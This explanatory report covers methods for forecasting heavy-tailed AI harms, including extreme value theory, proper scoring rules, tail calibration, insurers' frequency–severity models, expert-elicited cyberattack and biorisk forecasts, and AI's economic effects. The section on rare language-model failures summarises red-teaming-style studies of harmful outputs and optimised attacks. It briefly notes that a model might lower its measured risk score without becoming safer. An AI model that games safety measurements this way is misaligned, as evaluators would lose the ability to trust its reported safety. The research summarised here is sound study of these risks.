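The probabilities also set a maximum for expected deaths. Between 1,000 and 10,000 deaths, the exceedance probability is at most 10%, so this range adds at most 900 expected deaths. The same reasoning for every range up to 10 million gives a maximum total of 40,600. The five probabilities therefore determine this part of the harm to within a factor of about three.

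A single threshold is much less useful. If the forecaster gave only the 10% chance of more than 1,000 deaths, the expected number of deaths could be anywhere from 100 to about 800 million, assuming a world population of 8 billion. One question in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a single threshold. Superforecasters and experts both predicted about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

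Using all five thresholds narrows the possible range to between 12,970 and about 8 million, so a set of thresholds provides some information even though a single one provides almost none.

Almost all the remaining uncertainty is about disasters with more than 10 million deaths. If that tail is Pareto, it adds 5,000 expected deaths at an index of 3, 20,000 at 1.5 and 100,000 at 1.1. The five probabilities fall by a factor of about three each time the threshold rises tenfold, which corresponds to an index of 0.5. If that pattern continued up to the world's population, the range above 10 million would add about 546,000 expected deaths.

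Asking about a higher threshold helps, but the answer is harder to check. If the forecaster also gave a 0.01% chance of more than 1 billion deaths, the minimum would rise by 99,000, from 12,970 to 111,970. By the 3/p rule given earlier, an evaluator would need about 30,000 such questions to be likely to see at least one event. Errors in the probabilities for the highest thresholds are the hardest to detect, and they also change the minimum most. In the original set, changing the first probability from 10% to 20% raises the minimum by only 100 deaths, while changing the last from 0.1% to 0.2% raises it by 9,000.

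Taleb notes that reproducing an open-ended payoff exactly would take an infinite series of yes-or-no bets. But if an insurer pays $1,000 per death for up to 10 million deaths, the five probabilities put its expected payout between $13 million and $41 million, whatever the tail looks like beyond the cap. This supports Taleb's view that risk management is more about changing the payoff than making good forecasts, though the insurer still needs those probabilities to set a price. Whoever bears the losses above the cap also needs an estimate of the tail.

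## Estimating and testing the tail of a distribution

The expected harm from an open-ended risk often depends on disasters larger than any on record. Extreme value theory gives a standard way to extend a distribution beyond its largest recorded case. The result is usually very uncertain, and a forecast with the wrong tail can still get an excellent score.

### Fitting the tail

Analysts most often use the peaks-over-threshold method, which fits a curve only to cases above a high threshold u, because small cases contain little information about the far tail. It relies on a theorem that Allen and colleagues credit to Balkema and de Haan (1974). For a broad class of distributions, the higher the threshold, the more closely the excesses over it follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

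P(X > u + y, given that X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here y is the excess, σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and its index α is 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the excesses are exponential. If ξ is negative, the quantity has a maximum.

Take an invented record of 100 AI incidents whose 20 largest losses, in millions of dollars, are 5.5, 6, 6, 6.5, 7, 7.5, 8, 8.5, 9, 9.5, 12, 13, 15, 17, 20, 25, 32, 45, 80 and 200. With a threshold of $10 million, the steps are:

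1. Ten of the 100 incidents exceed the threshold, so the chance of exceeding it is about 10%.
2. Subtracting 10 from each of those ten losses gives excesses from 2 to 190.
3. The values that make these excesses most probable are ξ = 0.66 and σ = 15.8, so the tail index is about 1.5.
4. A loss above $1 billion is an excess above 990, so its probability is 0.10 × (1 + 0.66 × 990/15.8)^(−1/0.66), or about 1 in 3,000 incidents.

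Other thresholds give quite different answers.

| Threshold | Incidents above it | Estimated tail index | Chance of a loss above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 20 | 1.2 | 1 in 1,700 |
| $10 million | 10 | 1.5 | 1 in 3,000 |
| $20 million | 5 | 2.9 | 1 in 14,000 |

A higher threshold improves the theorem's approximation but leaves fewer cases to fit. Analysts usually try several thresholds and look for a range over which the estimate is stable, but this record has none.

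Sampling error is also large. With k excesses, the standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√k, which is 0.52 for the $10 million threshold. A 95% interval for ξ runs from about −0.4 to 1.7, so the ten losses are compatible with both a fixed maximum loss and an infinite mean. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 275 excesses, or 2,750 incidents at the same threshold.

### Averages and caps

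The average of a record of heavy-tailed outcomes is usually below the true mean, although the errors cancel over many records if the true mean is finite. Suppose 99% of accidents cost $1 million and 1% cost $1 billion, so the true mean is about $11 million. A record of 50 accidents has a 60% chance of containing no $1 billion accident, in which case its average is $1 million. If it contains one, its average is about $21 million.

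The same thing happens with a Pareto distribution. At a tail index of 1.1, the largest 1% of outcomes contribute 66% of the mean, but a record of 100 cases has a 37% chance of containing none of them. The average of a record without them is typically about a third of the true mean.

A fitted tail partly corrects for the missing cases. In the invented record, losses above $5 million add $5.3 million to the average loss per incident. The curve fitted to these losses raises this to $8.9 million because it allows for losses larger than $200 million.

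If the fitted index is 1 or below, the mean is infinite, which can't be right for a quantity with a cap, such as deaths. Pasquale Cirillo and Taleb's "shadow mean" deals with this case. Let L be the smallest value under study and H the cap. They replace each value y with

z = L − H · ln((H − y)/(H − L)).

This transformation barely changes values far below the cap but moves the cap to infinity. An analyst can then fit a heavy tail to the z values, convert the fitted distribution back to the original scale and calculate its mean, which is now finite.

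If z has a Pareto distribution with index α = 0.5 and the cap H is much larger than L, the mean is approximately 1.77 × √(L × H). With L at 1,000 deaths, a cap of 80 million gives a mean of about 500,000 deaths, and a cap of 8 billion gives about 5 million, so raising the cap 100-fold raises the mean about tenfold. For any index below 1, the mean grows in proportion to H^(1−α). At an index of 1.1, the same change of cap raises the mean by only about 17%.

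In the example with the 8 billion cap, more than 95% of the mean comes from disasters that kill over 50 million people. If the record has no disaster that large, the shadow mean depends almost entirely on the assumption that the same tail continues up to the cap. The plain average is still worse, since it leaves out any disaster larger than the worst one so far.

### Rare failures of language models

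AI developers can collect one kind of tail data cheaply by running a model on a very large number of prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, used such data to forecast failures too rare to appear in a small test.

Their method starts with the probability p that the model's response to a given prompt shows some unwanted behaviour, such as giving help it should refuse. This probability may be tiny but is rarely zero, so a prompt is informative even if the model never fails on it during testing. They convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which has no upper limit. Extreme value theory suggests that the highest scores should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

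Each time the number of prompts grows by a given factor, −ln p for the riskiest prompt falls by a fixed factor. In a hypothetical example, the riskiest prompt in 10 has a p of e^(−16), or about 1 in 9 million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of e^(−8), or about 1 in 3,000. Multiplying the number of prompts by 100 has halved −ln p, so extending the line gives e^(−4), or 1.8%, for the riskiest prompt in 100,000 and e^(−2), or 14%, for the riskiest in 10 million.

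Jones and colleagues used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000.

They also forecast how often prompts would exceed a given level of risk. The tail method's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 6 or 7, while those from a bell curve fitted to all the scores were off by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000. This is strong evidence for fitting the tail separately, since a curve that describes ordinary prompts well can be useless for predicting the worst ones.

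The method assumes that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as test prompts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that people may start using it in new ways. They tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, but a deployment with a billion prompts is six orders of magnitude larger than a test with 1,000.

Follow-up studies have had mixed results. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts from a random split of 7,725 harmful queries into 30% for testing and 70% for deployment. But the queries were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, so most requests probably had paraphrases in both sets. Queries in a real deployment would be less similar to the test queries.

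In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. They explain that forecasts can be too low if the scores rise faster than a straight line, or if deployment includes a rare and dangerous kind of prompt that the test set lacks. In one of their constructed experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one.

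If common prompts contain little information about the rare ones, a better forecasting formula can't solve the problem. Schwarzer and Niekum instead fine-tuned the model so that its highest scores followed the line more closely. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the constructed experiment. A gentler version of the training cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. The training needs a large set of prompts that includes the rare kinds, so it can't protect against a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. A model might also learn to lower its measured score without becoming safer.

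Direct estimates of failure rates also depend on the choice of prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated the probability of extreme resource use in 12 models and found that it varied substantially with the prompt distribution. A failure probability therefore means little unless the evaluator states which prompts it applies to.

Even when researchers know the true probability, they may disagree about which estimate is best. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared methods for estimating the probabilities of small models' outputs, where the true probabilities were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Their method often did best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, an older method that tends to overestimate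 could do better. They also propose a proper scoring rule that gives a finite penalty to an estimate of exactly zero.

All of these studies forecast what a model will output. An insurer would also need to know how much damage such an output causes, and the damage could have its own heavy tail.

### The forecaster's dilemma

After a disaster, people tend to praise whoever predicted it and blame whoever didn't. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) cites the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the lack of a warning, though the supreme court later acquitted the scientists.

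This kind of judgement rewards exaggeration. In a simulation by Lerch and colleagues, each of 10,000 outcomes was the sum of a predictable part and random noise. A "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part and the size of the noise. An "unconditional" forecaster knew only the long-run distribution, and an "extremist" always added 2.5 to the perfect forecast. The table gives each forecaster's average CRPS, the score for whole distributions introduced earlier, where lower is better.

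| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, largest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the largest 5% of outcomes. Most of those outcomes were large partly because of unpredictable noise, so even the perfect forecasts were too low. If evaluators count only outcomes above a threshold, a forecaster's best strategy is to always put all the probability above it. The extremist's advantage on large outcomes shrinks as outcomes become more predictable, and if the noise is small enough, the perfect forecaster wins even on those.

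Evaluators can avoid the dilemma by selecting cases based on what the forecaster said beforehand. For example, they can safely check every forecast that gave a disaster at least a 10% chance. They can also use the threshold-weighted CRPS, which includes all outcomes but scores only the part of each forecast above the threshold. In the simulation, it again ranked the perfect forecaster first, though only just ahead of the unconditional one.

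The threshold-weighted CRPS has a weakness when no outcome exceeds the threshold r. By its formula, the score in each such case is

∫ P(X > z)² dz, from z = r to infinity,

where P is the forecaster's probability. Any probability above the threshold makes this worse, so the lighter tail wins.

As an illustration, suppose two forecasters both give a 1% chance each year to damage above $1 billion, but beyond that point one uses a tail index of 2 and the other uses a heavier tail with an index of 1.1. In a year without such damage, they score 0.033 and 0.083 respectively (in millions of dollars, where lower is better). If a $10 billion loss occurs, the heavier-tailed forecast scores better by about 23, which offsets the advantage the lighter-tailed forecast would build up over 460 years without such damage. Because the scoring rule is proper, the true distribution has the best expected score,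 but it may not rank first in a short record.

Weighting doesn't add information about the tail either. When Lerch and colleagues tested how often different scores identified the better of two forecasts, the ordinary log score often did better than the weighted scores. The two forecasts differed in the middle as well as in the tails, so the log score had more data to use.

### What no score can detect

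Some errors in the tail barely change a forecast's expected score under any proper scoring rule. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that no scoring rule guarantees that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the true tail index. Asking for the whole distribution doesn't solve the problem, because a forecast with a completely wrong tail can come arbitrarily close to the best expected score.

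A mixture of two distributions shows why. Suppose the true distribution is exponential with a mean of 1. A forecaster gives it a weight of 99.9% and gives the other 0.1% to a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 0.8. However small the Pareto share is, it dominates far enough into the tail, so the forecast has a tail index of 0.8 and an infinite mean. But the forecast's probability density is at least 99.9% of the true density everywhere, so its log score can never be more than 0.001 below that of the correct forecast. With a Pareto share of one in a million, the limit is 0.000001.

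A tail that is too light also goes undetected until a large enough outcome occurs. Allen and colleagues show that using several scoring rules together doesn't help. Forecasters can still use scores to compare forecasts in the range where outcomes are plentiful, but beyond that range they have to choose the tail based on theory or knowledge of the risk.

### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues propose a separate check, tail calibration, which tests occurrence and severity for outcomes above a high threshold t:

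- Occurrence: the number of outcomes above t should match the sum of the probabilities that the forecasts gave to exceeding t.
- Severity: when an outcome y exceeds t, the forecast should also be right about how far. If F(x) is the forecast probability of a value up to x, then (F(y) − F(t))/(1 − F(t)) is the position of the outcome within the forecast's own tail, from 0 to 1. Over many such outcomes, these positions should be spread evenly.

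Formally, both conditions must hold in the limit as t rises towards the largest possible value. In practice, an evaluator checks them at several high thresholds.

A single plot combines them. For each u between 0 and 1, the evaluator counts the outcomes above t whose position is at most u and divides that count by the expected number of outcomes above t. If the forecasts are tail calibrated, the result is close to u, so the plot follows the diagonal.

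For example, suppose the probabilities in 1,000 forecasts imply 20 outcomes above t, but 30 occur. The plot ends at 30/20 = 1.5 instead of 1. If only 6 of the 30 are in the lower half of the forecast's tail, the plot is at 6/20 = 0.3 when u is 0.5. The forecasts therefore underestimated both how often extreme outcomes would occur and how large they would be.

Ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee any of this. In one of their examples, outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the forecaster is a version of the "unfocused" one described earlier, whose biases cancel in the usual quantile check. But on average, these forecasts give a 30% chance of an outcome above 0.9, when the true chance is 10%, and a 25.5% chance of an outcome above 0.99, when the true chance is 1%.

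Tail calibration also doesn't show which forecast is most useful. In another example, each outcome follows an exponential distribution whose rate changes from case to case. A forecaster who knows the rate should issue a thin-tailed forecast, while one who doesn't should issue a heavy-tailed forecast with an index of 4. Both forecasts are tail calibrated. A heavy tail can therefore reflect what the forecaster doesn't know, and two well-calibrated forecasters may disagree about the tail index because one has better information.

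In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could be trained to be tail calibrated. They forecast wind speeds three days ahead at 124 UK weather stations and defined an extreme as more than 12.5 metres per second, roughly the top 2.5% of speeds. All three types of model they tried, including neural networks, were badly calibrated for these extremes, and using more flexible models didn't fix the problem.

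Wessel and colleagues then added a penalty for poor tail calibration to the score that the models were trained to optimise. This made the forecasts of extreme winds more reliable, but overall calibration and accuracy got worse. Real models are simplifications, so improving the fit in one place can worsen it elsewhere. There would be no trade-off if a model could represent the true distribution. When they penalised only errors in severity and ignored occurrence, performance on every other measure became much worse.

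### Expected shortfall

Banks and insurers often summarise a tail by its expected shortfall, which is the average loss in a given share of the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. For a Pareto tail, it equals the loss at which those cases begin, multiplied by the factor α/(α − 1) from the expected-harm formula. Unlike a quantile alone, expected shortfall reflects how large the losses are beyond that point.

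No scoring rule can reward forecasters for stating expected shortfall correctly if that is the only number they give. Two very different investments can have the same expected shortfall over their worst 10% of cases. The first always loses $10, so its expected shortfall is $10. The second has a 5% chance of losing $20 and otherwise loses nothing. Half of its worst 10% of cases lose $20 and half lose nothing, so its expected shortfall is also $10.

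Suppose a coin flip decides which of the two investments someone holds. They then have a 2.5% chance of losing $20 and a 50% chance of losing $10. The worst 10% of cases consists of 2.5% at $20 and 7.5% at $10, so the average loss in those cases is $12.50. A forecast's expected score for the coin flip is the average of its expected scores for the two investments. So a rule that correctly gives $10 the best expected score for each investment must also give it the best expected score for the coin flip, where the right answer is $12.50.

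Asking for the quantile as well solves the problem. Let v be the loss that a share q of cases exceeds. Then

expected shortfall = v + (average of max(X − v, 0)) / q.

Once v is known, the rest is an ordinary average, which squared error can score. In the example, v is $10 for the first investment and $0 for the second, so the two correct answers now differ. Brehmer and Strokorb credit Fissler and Ziegel with showing that a single rule can score both numbers together. No such rule exists for the tail index, even if any fixed number of well-behaved extra quantities are scored with it.

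### How much data the tests need

Even in ideal conditions, these tests need many extreme cases. If a tail is exactly Pareto above a known threshold, an analyst needs about 30 cases above the threshold to tell whether its index is 1.1 or 2 with at most a 5% risk of error either way. Telling 1.1 from 1.5 takes about 110. If one incident in 100 exceeds the threshold, the analyst needs records of roughly 3,000 incidents for the easier comparison and 11,000 for the harder one. Both comparisons would require more records if incidents had shared causes.

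Weather services can collect this much data because they issue forecasts for many places every day, and researchers can generate thousands of prompts for a language model. But there are too few AI accidents with very large, measured losses for these tests. Waiting for more accidents may not be enough, because AI systems change quickly and accidents involving older systems may come from a different distribution.

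## How the size of AI harms and gains is forecast

Few records of very large AI losses exist, so forecasters usually estimate the size of a harm by estimating its parts separately and combining them. Insurers estimate the number of incidents and the loss per incident, while researchers who study AI misuse often split an attack into steps. The most detailed recent forecasts of economic gains come from a survey.

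### Frequency and severity

Insurers commonly forecast annual losses with a frequency–severity model. It has one distribution for the number of incidents in a year, N, and another for the loss from each incident, X. The total annual loss is

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N.

If the losses don't depend on how many incidents occur, the mean of S is the mean number of incidents multiplied by the mean loss. The rest of the distribution usually requires a simulation:

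1. Draw the number of incidents for one year.
2. Draw a loss for each incident and add them up.
3. Repeat this for many thousands of simulated years.
4. For each threshold, count the share of years in which the total is higher. Plotting these shares gives the exceedance curve.

Suppose a company's AI agents cause an incident once every five years on average, and the median loss is $1 million. An analyst could model the losses with a lognormal distribution, using a standard deviation of 1.5 for the logarithm of the loss, or with a Pareto distribution, using a tail index of 1.1. The table gives the results for both, calculated numerically, in millions of dollars.

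| | Lognormal losses | Pareto losses |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss per incident | 1 | 1 |
| Mean loss per incident | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| Mean annual loss | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Annual loss exceeded in 1 year in 100 | 12 | 8 |
| Average annual loss in the worst 1% of years | 28 | 90 |
| Chance of more than 10 in a year | 1 in 80 | 1 in 120 |
| Chance of more than 100 in a year | 1 in 4,600 | 1 in 1,600 |
| Chance of more than 1,000 in a year | 1 in 2.4 million | 1 in 20,000 |

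The average loss in the worst 1% of years (the expected shortfall) is about three times as high with the Pareto distribution as with the lognormal. But the loss exceeded in 1 year in 100 is higher with the lognormal, so an insurer that looked only at that figure would think the Pareto risk was smaller.

A simulation can also miss much of a heavy tail. In this example, 10,000 simulated years contain about 2,000 incidents, so on average only one comes from the top 1 in 2,000 of the loss distribution. Incidents that large contribute half of the mean loss if losses are Pareto, but only 4% if they are lognormal.

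Simple versions of the model also assume incidents are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 100 such companies and therefore expects 20 incidents a year. If the incidents are independent, the chance of more than 50 in one year is below 1 in 100 million. Now suppose only 18 of those expected incidents are independent, and the other two come from a 2% chance that a flaw in a widely used AI model causes an incident at all 100 companies. The insurer still expects 20 incidents a year, but the chance of more than 50 is now 2%.

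### Scenario models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

Many AI risks have no past losses on which to base a model. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early models of these risks must rely heavily on expert judgement, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already uses to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants. To build a scenario model, researchers split one type of harm into steps, each conditional on the ones before it, ask experts to estimate each step, and simulate the product of those estimates.

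Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models in a project led by the research organisation SaferAI. The scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In each one,

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The researchers estimated each attack's chance of success by splitting the attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They first used crime statistics, case studies and expert review to estimate every factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. They then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given task from one of two cybersecurity benchmarks.

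Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 invited, made these estimates for ransomware attacks on small businesses. For each factor and benchmark task, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates for the ransomware model alone, so for the other eight scenarios Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different experts.

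In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the AI systems of late 2025 than without AI. The largest increase was for phishing by amateurs. Expected harm was lower for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the language model predicted that AI tools would hinder the attackers. The model also often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than those in the no-AI estimates, which can lower the mean even if the median doesn't change. For example, if damage is lognormal with a median of $1 million, reducing the standard deviation of its logarithm from 1.5 to 0.5 lowers the mean from $3.1 million to $1.1 million.

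Murray and colleagues compared the language model's estimates with the human experts' on the ransomware scenario. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiplied, the increase in total risk that the experts expected was in some cases more than ten times the model's estimate. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

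Multiplying the success rates of individual steps can also give the wrong answer when the steps are dependent. Suppose an attack has five steps, and half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 80% of the time, while the other half succeed 20% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 50%, and multiplying the five rates gives a 3% chance of completing the attack. But the true chance for a random attacker is 16%, because those who get past the early steps are mostly skilled.

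Murray and colleagues tried to allow for this by asking experts for the chance of each step given success at the one before. But an expert who considers only the previous step would get 11% in the example. The models also treat every step as a complete success or failure, so they leave out cases such as a clumsy break-in that makes the attacker easier to catch later.

The four main factors can also depend on each other. If AI has an even chance of doubling each factor and otherwise leaves it unchanged, expected harm becomes 5.1 times as large when the factors are independent and 8.5 times as large when they all double together. The simulation captures some of this dependence by drawing all the factors from one expert at a time, so a generally worried expert's high answers stay together.

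The models provide little information about extreme losses. For quantities such as damage, Murray and colleagues used a distribution with a fixed maximum, fitted to each expert's range. The output also describes uncertainty about expected annual harm, not how harm varies from year to year. A 10% chance that expected harm is above $1 billion a year is therefore different from a 10% chance of losing more than $1 billion in a given year. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail, and suggest modelling that tail separately.

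### Biological risk from language models

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would deliberately or accidentally cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The table gives the experts' median answers.

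| Condition | Annual probability |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test about laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards are measures by AI companies to stop users from bypassing their models' restrictions, and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. According to the institute's memo, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the AI companies would also have to keep their leading models' weights private.

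Working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the institute then found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched top virologists on the test, which most participants had expected only after 2030. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists taken after the o3 result. Their median forecast for a similar event was still 0.3%, rather than the 1.5% implied by the earlier forecasts. The panel was different, but the experts in the original study may also have imagined that an AI system able to pass the test would be more useful in a laboratory than o3 was.

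A randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site tested this more directly. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks. Some had only the internet, and the rest also had mid-2025 language models. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the group with language models to complete all three tasks. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%, consistent with 5 of 76 people and 4 of 77. With so few successes, the results are compatible with language models doing anything from greatly reducing the success rate to almost tripling it. After seeing the results, the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their median probability of an epidemic from 0.3% to 0.2%.

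Respondents in all these surveys forecast the probability of crossing a threshold, not the expected number of deaths. A 0.3% annual chance of more than 100,000 deaths implies at least 300 expected deaths a year, and a 1.5% chance implies at least 1,500. If the average epidemic above the threshold killed 5 million people, the expected deaths would be 15,000 and 75,000 a year.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models the distribution of deaths, but only for attacks by individuals or very small groups. The model starts with the number of people in various categories of education and estimates how many could make a virus, would try in a given year and would avoid being stopped. It then estimates the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic and how many people would die. In Righetti's main scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates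 to make a virus like influenza and helps attackers plan. Without further safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. If AI also helped attackers find more dangerous viruses, he estimates that expected deaths would be 50,000 a year.

Righetti's 90% ranges run from 146 to 35,000 deaths a year without the AI assistance and from 1,200 to 305,000 with it. His central estimates are the medians of simulated results. If the results are roughly lognormal, ranges this wide imply that the means are about four times the medians, or around 8,000 and 58,000 deaths a year. A government needs the means to weigh costs against benefits.

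### Growth and employment

The size of AI's benefits is also uncertain. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed people between October 2025 and February 2026 for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed the survey. Reweighting the economists' answers by experience and location made little difference.

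Participants forecast how the US economy would do, both overall and under each of three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, compared with 47% for moderate progress and 39% for slow progress.

The next table gives median forecasts of annual GDP growth for 2045–2049 and of labour force participation (the share of adults working or looking for work) in 2050. The ranges run from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th percentile. For comparison, growth averaged about 2.4% in 2021–2025, and participation was 62.6% in January 2025.

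| Group | GDP growth | GDP growth, rapid scenario | Participation | Participation, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Participation would fall even without rapid AI progress, partly because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues compare the slow and rapid scenarios and attribute about 10 million lost jobs by 2050 to rapid AI progress.

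The medians leave out a lot of uncertainty. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' full distributions for the rapid scenario, the 80% range for participation in 2050 ran from about 45% to 65%. Combining them also raised the 90th percentile for growth from 7.0% to 8.4%, because the combined distribution includes disagreement between economists.

Even the combined distributions leave out the far tail. Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% a year so that a few extreme answers wouldn't dominate the variance, although some experts forecast much more. The cap has little effect on the median but could greatly lower expected output. Suppose that over 25 years there is a 90% chance of 3.5% annual growth and a 10% chance of 10%. On average, the economy grows to 3.2 times its initial size. If the less likely rate is instead 30%, a figure that appears in the literature on explosive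 growth, the average is 73 times. The median is 2.4 times in both cases.

Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement about AI's long-run economic outcomes came from different beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI, rather than from different expectations of AI progress. They split the variance of the forecasts into a part from different scenario probabilities and a part from different forecasts within the same scenario. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they expect different AI progress.

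A quarter of economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, moving from 6.7% to 20% raises expected growth by only about 0.13 points. Keeping the probability at 14% but replacing the economists' median growth forecast for that scenario with the AI experts' raises expected growth by more, about 0.25 points.

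The result depends on how the survey separates AI progress from its effects. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, but the long-run forecasts are for around 2050. If two economists agree about AI in 2030 but disagree about how much it will improve over the following 20 years, the method counts this as disagreement about effects. The same happens if they imagine different AI systems when they read the rapid scenario. Cunningham could therefore still be partly right about the long run.

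### What incident records can support

Records of past incidents have serious gaps, even though they seem like a better basis for estimating severity than expert judgement. Murray and colleagues found that attackers publish little and usually mention only their successes, while victims may hide attacks to protect their reputations and can't report those they never detect. Different sources also gave widely different values for the same statistic.

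Suppose 1,000 AI incidents occur, of which 990 cost $100,000 each and 10 cost $100 million each. If the public learns about a tenth of the small ones and all of the large ones, the record contains 109 incidents with an average loss of $9.3 million, while the true average is $1.1 million. An analyst who takes both the number of incidents and the average loss from this record underestimates the total loss by only 8%, because the low count nearly offsets the high average. But if the analyst multiplies the recorded average by the correct count of 1,000, the estimate is more than eight times the true total.

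Selective reporting can also change the apparent tail index. If losses have an index of 1.5 and the chance that a loss is reported is proportional to its size raised to the power 0.4, the reported losses have an index of 1.1. The average loss beyond a high threshold then appears to be 11 times the threshold instead of three times. If companies are better at hiding their largest losses, the apparent index is too high instead.

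Exposure, the amount of AI use that could lead to an incident, also changes quickly. If incidents rise from 10 to 40 a year while use grows tenfold, the rate per use has fallen by 60%. Severity may change at the same time, for instance if companies let AI agents make payments that the agents could previously only suggest. Criminals also change their methods. According to Murray and colleagues, the ransomware group Cl0p used to encrypt its victims' data as well as steal it, but now increasingly only steals it. Data more than a year old may therefore be misleading, but using only the latest year leaves very few cases.

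Near misses are evidence of how severe AI harms could be, but they usually have no measured loss. For example, an AI agent might delete a company's records on a day when the company happens to have a backup. If 100 such incidents each had a 1% chance of causing a $100 million loss, the expected total loss would be $100 million, but there would be a 37% chance that none of them caused a loss. An analyst can include near misses by estimating how likely each was to become a disaster, but these estimates rely on the expert judgement that the data were meant to replace.

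### How insurers treat AI losses

Insurers have traditionally covered many AI losses under policies that don't mention AI. In January 2026, the insurance data company Verisk introduced standard generative AI exclusions that insurers can add to general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims by others. The main exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The exclusion defines generative AI broadly, as a machine-learning system trained on data that can create content or responses.

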